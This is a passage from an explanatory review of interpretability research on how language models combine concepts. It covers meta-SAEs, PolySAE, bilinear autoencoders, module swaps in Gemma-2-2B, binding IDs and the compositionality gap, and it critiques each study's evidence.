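The first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method uses the similarity of decoder directions to predict which case applies. When two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents were compared, 657 latents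 in the larger one, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one. Other latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

The second method takes the latents apart. A meta-SAE is an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. It approximates each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents:

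$$d_i \approx c + \sum_j m_{ij} u_j$$

Here $u_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $m_{ij}$ is the amount of it in latent $i$, and $c$ is a constant offset. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

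To test the labels, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time on 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Training the directions would raise that figure somewhat, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the latents share structure. Nearly half of the variance remains unexplained, so adding up the labelled parts of "Einstein" does not fully reproduce it.

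The adjective test treats any two latents as completely different. If the SAE replaces a "garden tool" latent with a "coloured tool" latent, the test records a loss, even if both latents contain the same "tool" component. Repeating the test with meta-latents would show how much of the loss comes from such substitutions.

Meta-latents may not be the atoms either, because a meta-SAE also has to use few units at a time and so could merge or divide concepts for the same reasons as an ordinary SAE. The meta-SAE's units closely resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2, and stitching had shown that small SAEs miss information. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

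The decompositions also don't show that GPT-2 builds the Einstein direction from these parts. The direction may overlap with "scientist" because later layers should treat Einstein as a scientist, even if the model retrieves the whole direction at once from the name.

### PolySAE: a decoder that multiplies latents

Another way to handle failures of addition is to change the decoder, as *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) does. Its opening example is the word "Starbucks". A standard SAE can give Starbucks its own latent, which hides any relation to stars or coffee. Or it can activate the "star" and "coffee" latents, which gives the same reconstruction as a text where the two concepts just occur together. PolySAE keeps both latents and adds a term to the reconstruction that depends on the product of their activations.

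The encoder is the usual linear one and gives a sparse list of latent strengths, $z$. The decoder then has three parts besides the offset:

$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2\, y_2 + \lambda_3\, y_3$$

The first part, $Az$, is the ordinary sum of decoder directions. The quadratic part $y_2$ depends on products of two strengths and the cubic part $y_3$ on products of three. Training sets the weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, and if both are zero, PolySAE is a standard SAE.

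Giving every pair its own direction would be far too expensive. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 268 million ordered pairs, and with 768 numbers for each direction that comes to about 206 billion parameters. PolySAE uses a low-rank form instead:

$$y_2 = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (u_r \cdot z)^2\, c_r$$

Each $u_r$ is a vector of weights on the latents. These vectors have unit length and are perpendicular, which keeps them from duplicating each other. For each $u_r$, the decoder takes the weighted sum of the active latents, squares it and multiplies the result by a direction $c_r$. The cubic part works the same way, with a cube in place of the square. For GPT-2 Small, $R$ is 64, and the extra parameters enlarge the SAE by only about 3%.

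With a single weight list, one can follow the calculation by hand. Let the weights be 0.6 for "star" and 0.8 for "coffee", with each latent at strength one when active:

| Active latents | Squared term |
|---|---|
| star | $0.6^2 = 0.36$ |
| coffee | $0.8^2 = 0.64$ |
| both | $(0.6 + 0.8)^2 = 1.96$ |

On its own, each latent contributes 0.36 or 0.64, which add up to 1. The remaining 0.96 is the interaction, $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.8$, which exists only when both are on. So about half of the quadratic term here comes from the latents' self-terms rather than from combining them. The self-terms let a single latent's contribution grow faster than its strength. For example, "star" at strength two gives 1.44 instead of 0.72. If PolySAE reconstructs activations better than a standard SAE, some of the improvement could come from these self-terms.

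The low-rank form also limits what the interactions can express. With one weight list, every pair of latents shifts the reconstruction along the same line, $c_1$. With 64 lists, the interactions for all pairs lie in the same 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. "Starbucks" can therefore have its own mixture of the shared directions, but not a direction independent of them.

### Probing with one latent and with five

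Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and standard SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on four models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. They tried to predict labels such as a person's profession, the topic of a news story or the language of a text from the single most informative latent. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall. PolySAEs scored about 8 points higher than standard SAEs on average, which their summary reports as "8%". The table shows averages over the three kinds of sparsity. The values for five latents were calculated from the reported one-latent scores and the reported gains from using five.

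| Model | SAE, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | SAE, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

With five latents, the average advantage falls to about 5.5 points, and in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, it almost disappears. Standard SAEs seem to spread some of the same information over more latents. The probes use only the latents' strengths, so the quadratic and cubic terms can help only by changing which latents the encoder learns. That effect is useful, but predicting labels like profession and topic doesn't test whether the latents combine correctly.

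PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than the standard SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three, to the two decimals reported. The differences were small, and replacing the model's activations with either reconstruction preserved the model's predictions about equally well. A standard SAE is a special case of PolySAE, so the best possible PolySAE fits the training data at least as well. The higher error therefore probably resulted from how training went.

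### Interaction weights and co-occurrence

A product of two latents might reflect only that they often fire together. To test this in GPT-2 Small, Koromilas and colleagues computed an interaction strength for each pair from the quadratic decoder weights and compared it with how often the pair fired together in a million texts. The correlation was 0.06. For a standard SAE, the covariance of the two latents' strengths had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count.

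The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the covariance is computed from activations and the PolySAE figure from weights alone. Covariance is the average of $z_i z_j$ minus the product of the averages of $z_i$ and $z_j$. Since $z_i z_j$ is above zero only when both latents fire, covariance partly measures joint firing and should correlate with the co-occurrence count. A fairer comparison would use the weights of both SAEs, for example the similarity of decoder directions in the standard one. The PolySAE correlation of 0.06 makes it unlikely that the interactions simply copy co-occurrence, but random weights would also give a correlation near zero.

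The examples are better evidence that at least some interactions are meaningful. Strong pairs include "surgery" with "trans" in texts about gender reassignment surgery, and "workers" (and the ending "-ers") with "administration" at the word "administrators". GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with non-negligible strength, and about 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the combined concept. But the ratings used sentences in which both latents fired, and a sentence about Starbucks fits "star" and "coffee" whether or not the quadratic term does anything. The 12% should therefore be compared with the rate for pairs that fire together but interact weakly.

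### What a better fit would prove

Even a decoder that fitted much better would leave the model's own method open. Suppose the activation for a red triangle is $r + t + e$, where $e$ is an extra direction that appears only when both properties are present. A standard SAE can reconstruct this exactly with three latents, one each for red, triangle and the combination. PolySAE can do it with two latents and a product:

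$$z_r\, r + z_t\, t + z_r z_t\, e$$

Both descriptions give the same activation and the same error. An earlier MLP layer may well have computed a logical AND and added $e$ to the residual stream as one more feature. In that case, the features in the residual stream still add, even though computing $e$ took a nonlinear step. PolySAE's description is more compact and makes the relation between the parts explicit, which may be reason enough to use it. Testing whether the model uses $e$ as a combination requires a causal intervention that removes $e$ while leaving $r$ and $t$ in place, then a check that only the behaviour that needs both properties changes.

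Koromilas and colleagues ran a steering experiment, but it left out the interaction term. For 27 combined concepts, they added only the two linear decoder directions, $d_i + d_j$, to GPT-2 Small's activations. Steering with "Canada" and "oil" on a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline produced "Keystone XL" with PolySAE directions and "Trans Mountain pipeline" with standard ones. The PolySAE directions moved the target word up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases and beat the standard SAE's directions on 21 of the 27 concepts. The comparison favours PolySAE because the concepts came from its own list of good examples. More importantly, if adding two directions is enough to produce "Keystone XL", then later layers can combine them, which is closer to evidence for additive features than against them.

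Multiplying latents doesn't solve the binding problem either. If a red square with a blue triangle activates the same four latents at the same strengths as a blue square with a red triangle, the products of those strengths are also the same, so PolySAE gives the same reconstruction for both scenes.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Bilinear autoencoders put the multiplication in the encoder. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, define each latent as the product of two linear readings of the activation:

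$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

If $l_j$ reads red and $r_j$ reads square, and both readings are 0 or 1, the latent is 1 only when both properties are present. The autoencoder also reconstructs $xx^\top$, the table of all products of pairs of coordinates, instead of $x$. With 1,000 dimensions the table has a million entries, but the reconstruction error can be computed from inner products without building the table.

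The table is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so it loses the sign. This is convenient if both ends of a direction encode the same concept, but a drawback if they encode different ones. For example, the toy network put red and blue at opposite ends of an axis, so a latent that squares its reading along that axis responds equally to both.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to latents that add and subtract several squared readings. One such latent can cover a whole curved shape. If the days of the week lie on a circle at angles $\theta$, the sum $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta$ is 1 for every day, so a single latent can respond to all seven where an SAE would need several. The position within the plane still distinguishes the days.

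Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on a small Qwen 3.5 model. Atomic latents use one squared reading, composite latents use a few, and unrestricted latents use any number. In every layer tested, the unrestricted version reconstructed best and the atomic version worst. They see this as evidence that many concepts occupy several dimensions. But each version contains the previous one as a special case, so one would expect this order from greater flexibility alone. The shapes they found are more informative. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, and many of those latents had a recognisable theme. One covered references to the United States, with small clusters for the separate tokens of "U.S.", and another distinguished "for" in "for example" from other uses.

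The unrestricted latents, by contrast, spread over many dimensions, so the low-dimensional shapes appeared only when training imposed them. Individual latents also varied with the sparsity penalty. They agreed by 15–50% between autoencoders that differed only in that penalty, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Two dictionaries can thus keep nearly the same information and still divide it into different parts, which fits the doubts Leask and colleagues raised about canonical units.

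Dooms and colleagues left causal tests of their latents to future work. Ablating a composite latent would show whether the model uses the whole shape as a unit or only some of the directions within it.

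## Intervention experiments: changing one concept, one relation or one pairing

Ablation and steering can show whether a latent affects the answer, which co-firing counts and active sets can't. The prompt is the same with and without the intervention, so if the answer changes, the intervention must have caused it.

Swapping one concept for another is more informative than only removing one. If researchers ablate a "China" latent and the model no longer gives Beijing as China's capital, they may simply have damaged the model, since almost any large enough change to the activations will spoil an answer. If they also raise a "Nigeria" latent and the model answers "Abuja", damage is a poor explanation, because the model could have given thousands of other wrong answers but gave Nigeria's capital. A successful swap shows that certain directions *can* control the answer, but the model may normally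 produce it partly by other means.

### Building modules from a single prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ran such swaps on whole groups of latents in Gemma-2-2B. They used an SAE with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at every layer. Each prompt gave three worked examples (the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia) and then asked for a fourth. Their method has four steps:

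1. At each layer, keep every latent that is among the five most active on at least one token of the prompt.
2. Link two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, since these are too general to interpret.
4. Treat each group of latents that remains connected as a module.

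These modules span several layers, unlike the single-layer clusters that Clarke and colleagues studied. The wording of the prompt helps to separate the modules. "Capital city" occurs four times and "China" only once, so the latents that respond to each phrase have different patterns across the tokens and end up in different modules.

To measure a module's effect, the experimenters ablated all its latents and recorded the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Typically only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect. In one prompt, the model gave "Beijing" 97% probability. Without the China module, its top predictions were the capitals of other countries, with Madrid at 39%, Warsaw at 10% and Rome at 9.5%. Without the capital module, they were "the" (12%), "China" (6.7%) and "Beijing" (6.4%). So each ablation removed one part of the question, either the country or the request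 for its capital, and left the other.

For the swaps, they also increased the activation of each latent in another module by a fixed share of the highest activation it had reached during data collection. The prompts for this stage had different wording and no worked examples. The table shows the results when the prompt asked for the capital of China.

| Modules ablated | Modules raised | Most likely next tokens |
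|---|---|---|
| China | Nigeria | Abuja 87% |
| capital | language | Mandarin 35%, Chinese 28%, English 20% |
| capital | currency | Yuan 13%, yuan 11%, RMB 11% |
| China, capital | Nigeria, language | English 75% |
| China, capital | Nigeria, currency | Nigeria 43%, Naira 30% |

"Abuja" is the most convincing result here. "English" is correct for Nigeria, but it already had a probability of 20% when the experimenters changed only the relation and kept China as the country.

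The scoring was also lenient, because an answer of up to five tokens counted as correct if it contained the right word anywhere. When the prompt asked for China's language and the experimenters steered towards Nigeria's capital, the most likely first token was "Lagos", Nigeria's largest city. The full answer still counted as correct because it also named Abuja, the capital.

### Countries, translations and verbs

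Deng and colleagues ran every possible swap within three small tasks. The first covered the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and the second the translation of eleven English words into Spanish, French and German. In the third, the model had to give a synonym, an antonym, the past tense, the capitalised form or the first letter of eight verbs. It answered every question correctly before the interventions. These are the average success rates:

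| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Word translation | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Verb changes | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In the country task, the two swaps barely interfere with each other. If they failed independently, both would succeed about 89% of the time (0.96 × 0.93). The observed rate is 90%. In translation, the observed rate is ten points below the 74% that the same calculation gives. The comparison is rough because the experimenters tuned the steering strengths separately for joint swaps. Repeating the country task on the larger Gemma-2-9B gave similar rates of 0.93, 0.97 and 0.92.

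The country swaps are good evidence that the model handles concept and relation separately. They are weaker evidence of function composition, in which the model would apply a "capital of" function to whichever country is active, because simple addition could produce the same answers. Suppose the Nigeria module adds a point to the scores of "Abuja" and "Naira", and the capital module adds a point to "Abuja" and "Beijing". "Abuja" then wins with two points, even though nothing has looked up a capital. Deng and colleagues describe the modules in similar terms, as promoting tokens that relate to a country or that suit the type of fact.

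This works for only some relations. Relation swaps average 0.23, but the results range from 0.81 for first letters and 0.31 for capitalisation to zero for synonyms, antonyms and the past tense. "Capital city" and "first letter" each pick out a recognisable set of tokens that a module could promote. Synonyms have no such set, since almost any word is a synonym of something, and the set of past-tense forms is huge. Deng and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that attention heads handle these relations. That would fit earlier work by Todd and co-authors on "function vectors".

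Some modules also seem to represent something other than their labels. When the experimenters steered past-tense prompts for "break" and "hide" towards "sink", the model produced "sought" and "slid", so the module may represent "starts with s". Steering towards capitalisation produced phrases such as "The Past Tense Of The Word", which suggests that this module promotes title-style text and doesn't act on the particular verb.

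A third problem is that the verb interventions disrupted the model. About three quarters of the failed relation swaps produced nonsense, such as repeated words or fragments of code. Ablating verb modules also reduced accuracy on unrelated questions about countries to 73%. By contrast, ablating the country modules left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Tuning the intervention strength separately for each verb relation raised the success rate to 87.5% for first letters and 50% for capitalisation, but only to 3.1% for the past tense, and synonyms and antonyms stayed at zero. A badly chosen strength therefore does not fully explain the failures on the past tense, synonyms and antonyms.

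### Hand-picked modules and single latents

The method finds modules automatically, but people chose which ones to call "China" or "capital". The published labels for the latents were too unreliable to guide this choice. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a label mentioning Spain, and some modules for translation languages had labels about programming. For the country task, the experimenters therefore ablated the candidate modules and kept those that changed the answers in the most compositional way. In the other two tasks, no single module was enough, so they merged several that seemed relevant.

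Choosing the modules by hand makes the success rates somewhat circular, because the selection favoured modules that already behaved like separable concepts and relations. Circularity doesn't fully explain the results, since the steering prompts had new wording and the swaps required specific new answers. But the rates describe the best modules that people could find, not how often co-firing produces a usable module. Deng and colleagues suggest that future work replace the manual choice with a rule that takes the most influential modules shared by all prompts about a concept.

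The reported success rates are also the best from a search over steering strengths. Country swaps succeeded 87% of the time at a strength of 0.05, 96% at 0.10, 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. Relation swaps were less sensitive to strength, and their success rate stayed above 80% from 0.35 to 0.60. Choosing the strengths on some countries and testing them on others would give a fairer estimate.

As a baseline, Deng and colleagues repeated the country task with one latent in place of each module, picking the latent whose ablation changed the output most. Success fell to 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, which is 10 to 15 points lower than with modules. They conclude that the model spreads a concept over a population of latents. That may be right, but a single latent already accounts for most of the successes. They also don't say whether they retuned the strength for single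 latents. At a strength chosen for a large module, one latent would give a much weaker push.

### Computed at each layer, or carried forward

Because the links in a module run from each layer to the next, a drawing of the China module looks like a circuit, in which a latent at layer 3 produces one at layer 4, which produces another at layer 5. The links only record correlation, however, and their direction comes from the order of the layers. A transformer would produce many such correlations without any computation, because of how the residual stream passes from one layer to the next:

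$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$$

$F_\ell$ is everything that layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream, including what attention brings in from earlier tokens. If the stream contains a "China" direction and $F_\ell$ doesn't change it, the direction is still there one layer later. The SAEs at both layers will have a latent for it, and the two latents' activations will rise and fall together.

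A correlation within a single prompt is also easy to obtain. Suppose a latent at layer 5 has strength 8 on the token "China", a latent at layer 6 has strength 3 on it, and both are zero on every other token. Their correlation is exactly 1 whatever they represent, even if one stands for China and the other for long rivers.

Other work suggests that features are often carried forward from one layer to the next. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, 2024) linked latents in adjacent layers by correlation and found that a considerable number passed through from the layer before. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that most features in the residual stream change relatively little across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the automatically generated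 labels of matched latents at different layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the model that Deng and colleagues used, pairs with very similar directions had an average label similarity of 0.61, against 0.32 for pairs with little directional similarity. The gap was larger in GPT-2, where most of the closely matching pairs were latents for single tokens such as "Scott" and "Matt". Latents for country names are likely to behave in the same way.

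Balcells also found latents that looked like an AND or an OR of latents in the previous layer rather than a copy of one, and others that became more specialised with depth. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) followed chains of latents through GPT-2 Large. A latent for praise such as "excellent performance" kept one clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a latent for speech split into one for content and one for attribution. Requiring a correlation above 0.9 would probably find unsplit chains more easily than split ones, because a latent that splits fires on slightly different tokens from its successors.

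Most of the swap results don't help answer this question. Ablating a module or raising its activation tests the module as a whole, so a stack of copies would give the same results as a circuit. The advantage over single latents also fits both accounts. If each layer's latent captures only part of the "China" information, ablating the latents at twenty layers removes more of that information than ablating one, even if no latent in the stack computes another.

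The layers in which the modules appear are more informative. Eight of the ten country modules and all the word and verb modules begin in the first layer, and the China module continues through nearly all the later layers. We would expect this pattern if the model were carrying information forward, since the embedding already identifies the word. The relation modules for country facts appear only from about layer 11 of 26. Their first latents have no linked predecessor, so the model may compute something new there, although the method could also have missed weaker predecessors outside the top five. Either way, the later latents in these modules could still be copies of earlier ones.

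Ablating the "China" latent at layer 5 can't show whether the layer computes the "China" latent at layer 6 or the stream carries it there, because the latent at layer 6 would turn off in either case. A better test would remove the "China" direction only from the input to $F_5$ and leave it in the stream that bypasses the layer. If the latent at layer 6 stays on, the stream carried it, and if it turns off, the layer was computing it.

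Another option is to train the dictionaries on what each layer adds. *ReSAE* (2026) fits an affine map (a matrix plus a constant offset) that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one, then trains the later SAE on the part the map fails to predict:

$$r = h_{\text{later}} - A\,h_{\text{earlier}} - c$$

A "China" direction that passes through unchanged is predictable, so it mostly disappears from $r$, and any modules built from such dictionaries would have to rely on something else. The same paper warns that when several layers' dictionaries contain the same information, changing them all at once can have non-additive effects, because the copies duplicate or cancel one another. Raising a whole module changes them all at once, which may be one reason the country swaps stopped working at only slightly higher strengths.

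Deng and colleagues tried one method that focuses on what layers compute. They used transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. With transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, they had to lower the correlation threshold to 0.7, and the resulting modules were very large and overlapped heavily. Swaps of the translation language succeeded only about 27% of the time, compared with 98% with SAEs. These results would be expected if much of the SAE modules' coherence came from the residual stream, but they aren't clear evidence for that. On some prompts, ablating nearly all of the most active transcoder latents left the answer unchanged, which Deng and colleagues attribute partly to information that the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

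### Exchanging who goes with what

Each steering prompt in these experiments involved only one country or one word, so the model never had to keep two of them apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that do require this. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. Most of their experiments used Meta's LLaMA-30B.

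They proposed that the model marks each pair with a binding ID, a version of the identity tags described earlier. The vector at each name or country would then be a sum of two parts:

$$\text{name: } f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{country: } f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first part encodes which person or country it is. The second depends only on $k$, the pair's place in the list. To answer a question about Alice, the model would look for the country with the same $k$ as Alice.

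Two preliminary experiments supported this. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country in another prompt, the model placed Alice in that country's capital and still answered correctly about Bob. When they altered the position information as if the two countries had swapped places in the text, the pairing stayed almost the same, so the model wasn't matching people to countries by the tokens' positions.

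Feng and Steinhardt's main experiment swapped the IDs without changing the people or countries. They averaged the difference between second and first countries over 500 samples, so that the particular countries would cancel out and leave $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ (pairs are numbered from $k = 0$). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should make the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the *original* pairing.

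| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Either exchange alone reverses the answers, and making both restores them (last row), as expected if only the match between IDs matters. This recovery rules out damage as an explanation. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The model also had to turn "France" into "Paris" after the exchange, so it could still compute with the altered vectors. A harder version added a step by also giving the favourite colour of the person living in each city. In that version, exchanging one set of IDs lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy from about 0.76 to about 0.26, and exchanging both sets brought it back to about 0.74.

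These vectors largely transfer between tasks, so one that ties red to a triangle can also tie Alice to France. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from the task about people and capitals, which lowered accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added IDs from other tasks. IDs from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 0.71, and those from a task about favourite foods restored it to 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the task's own IDs.

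This makes binding somewhat less of a problem for dictionaries than Wattenberg and Viégas feared. These IDs recur across prompts and tasks, so an SAE could in principle have a latent for "belongs to the second pair", active at both Bob and Thailand. But the IDs may not divide neatly into latents. Weighted mixtures of them also worked as IDs, as long as the two in use were far enough apart for the model to distinguish, so the IDs seem to occupy a continuous space.

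The mechanism isn't universal. In a multiple-choice task, Feng and Steinhardt found that the fine-tuned model Tulu-13B stored each option's letter directly in the activations at the end of the option's text. Copying the activations from the last part of the word "Negative" and the space after it was almost enough to change which letter the model chose, although those tokens were identical in both prompts. Feng and Steinhardt froze the other activations during their main interventions, so those experiments tested how the model stores a pairing but not how it constructs one.

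### Three routes to the same answer

Two or three pairs make an easy case. *Mixing Mechanisms* used lists of up to 20 groups and examined how the model finds the answer once it reaches the question. The experimenters used interchange interventions, copying the residual stream at the last token of a second prompt into the run on the first. A shortened example looks like this:

| Place in list | First prompt | Second prompt |
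|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The first run gives "tea" without the copied vector, but with it the answer depends on what the vector contains. If the vector encodes a place in the list ("the second pair"), the answer should be "jam". If it encodes the name in the question ("Ann"), the model should find Ann in the first prompt and answer "ale". If it contains a pointer to the answer itself, the answer should be "pie". The paper calls these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

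All three mechanisms affected the answers. In an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, place in the list dominated at the beginning and end of a 20-group list, but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the indicated place, suggesting that the model represented the place only roughly. The other two mechanisms were more precise, and which of them the model used depended on word order. A token can't attend to later tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the token "tea" can take in information about "Tim", but not the reverse. The model therefore relied mainly on the name to answer questions about the last item in a group, and mainly on the pointer for questions about the first.

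"Pie" could also have appeared because the copied vector already contained the answer. To check, the experimenters changed Ann's food in the second prompt to cod, which the first prompt didn't mention. The model no longer gave the copied answer, so the vector must have held a pointer that had no target in the first prompt. When they copied the vector from one layer later, the model answered "cod", because by then it had retrieved the word.

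A formula combining the three mechanisms gives each group a score, with a broad peak around the indicated place and a sharp spike for each of the other two mechanisms. On a 0-to-1 measure of similarity, its predictions scored 0.95 against the model's answer probabilities. A formula that put all the weight on the indicated place scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for guessing all groups equally. This comparison understates how well the older account works, because much of the failure comes from assuming that the model represents the exact place. A broad peak alone gives an average similarity of about 0.76, so the name and the pointer account for the rise to 0.95.

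The experimenters found a similar mix in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though they fitted the formula to only two. When they inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler text between groups, the name-based signal weakened, and information about place nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may help explain why models tend to lose track of facts in the middle of long documents.

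The positional mechanism is compatible with the earlier finding that moving tokens had little effect. Feng and Steinhardt changed the tokens' apparent position in the text, whereas "place" here means a pair's position in the list, which is close to their $k$.

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer, because Tim is fourth in the list, "Tim" is the name in the question and the pointer leads to "tea". Someone reading the active latents at the last token might see "Tim", "tea" and "drinks" but could not tell which mechanism produced the answer. The experimenters could separate the mechanisms only because they built a second prompt in which each one led to a different drink or food.

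## Decoding the intermediate steps of a composed computation

If a model computes $g(f(x))$ in two steps, it has to represent $f(x)$ before it gives the answer. If it works out the capital of the state containing Dallas this way, a decoder applied to the middle layers should find Texas. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate result the bridge. Looking for the bridge is a more direct test of function composition than counting active latents, but the decoder may miss a bridge that is encoded in a form it can't read, or find one that the model doesn't use.

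### Logit lens, probes and patchscopes

At the last layer, a language model multiplies its residual stream vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector as the model does before unembedding, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. If "Texas" is near the top of the list, the layer probably represents Texas. The method needs no training, but it assumes that the earlier layer encodes a concept along the same direction that the last layer uses to output the word. This assumption is reasonable for late layers but less so for early ones. The method also works one token at a time, so it can detect a name like "Martin Scorsese" only through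 its first token.

A linear probe can detect a concept that doesn't align with an output word. The experimenter collects activations from labeled prompts, for example some whose bridge is Texas and some whose bridge is another state, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. But the classifier can use anything that correlates with the label. If every Texas prompt names a Texan city, a "Texas" probe may only be detecting city names.

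*Patchscopes* (2024) introduced decoders that use the model itself to interpret a vector. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues used a version of this method in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). A second prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x". They replace the vector at "x" with the one they want to read, then let the model continue. If the model describes John Lennon, they conclude that the vector encodes him. Patchscopes can read names that span several tokens, and they often work at layers where the logit lens doesn't.

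Methods that decode a vector by inserting it into a second run of the model assume that the model can interpret the vector outside its original context. They also let the model process the vector further, which can add information. If a vector encodes only the song "Imagine", the model might still mention John Lennon because it recalls the performer during the second run. The experimenters would then wrongly conclude that the model had identified the performer in the original run.

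### The compositionality gap

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) began by measuring how often models fail to combine steps they can do separately. They defined 18 two-step tasks. Some involve words, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish ("bogus", "authentic", "auténtico"). Others involve facts, such as finding the birth year of a film's director (*Cape Fear*, Martin Scorsese, 1942). The tasks also include arithmetic, such as adding 100 and doubling, as well as string reversal and colour rotation. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs with their final outputs, then a new input.

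The compositionality gap, a term from earlier work by Press and co-authors, is the share of examples where a model gets each hop right but the final answer wrong. In Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta, it ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared other models on four tasks with 100 examples each.

| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1B to 405B parameters | 72% → 39% |
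| OLMo 2, from 1B to 32B parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (reasoning) | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size helped less as models grew, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the 70B model and an instruction-tuned 405B model. Reasoning models didn't close the gap either, even though they can write out the bridge before they answer, which turns one two-step problem into two easier ones. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

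Some of the failures may have little to do with composition. The prompts never name the two functions, so the model has to infer them from ten input-output pairs. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

### Correct answers with and without a visible bridge

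They then used the logit lens to look for the bridge in Llama 3 3B, on examples where the model got both hops right. They dropped six tasks that had fewer than ten such examples with a correct final answer, leaving twelve. At each layer, they recorded the reciprocal rank of the bridge's first token, which is 1 if the token ranks first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. They used the highest value across layers to score how visible the bridge was.

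On the antonym-then-Spanish task, the English antonym rose to a clear peak before the Spanish answer appeared. On the film task, the director never became visible before the birth year. Adding 10 and doubling gave a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling, even though the tasks have the same structure. Khandelwal and Pavlick call processing compositional when the intermediate result is visible and direct when it is not.

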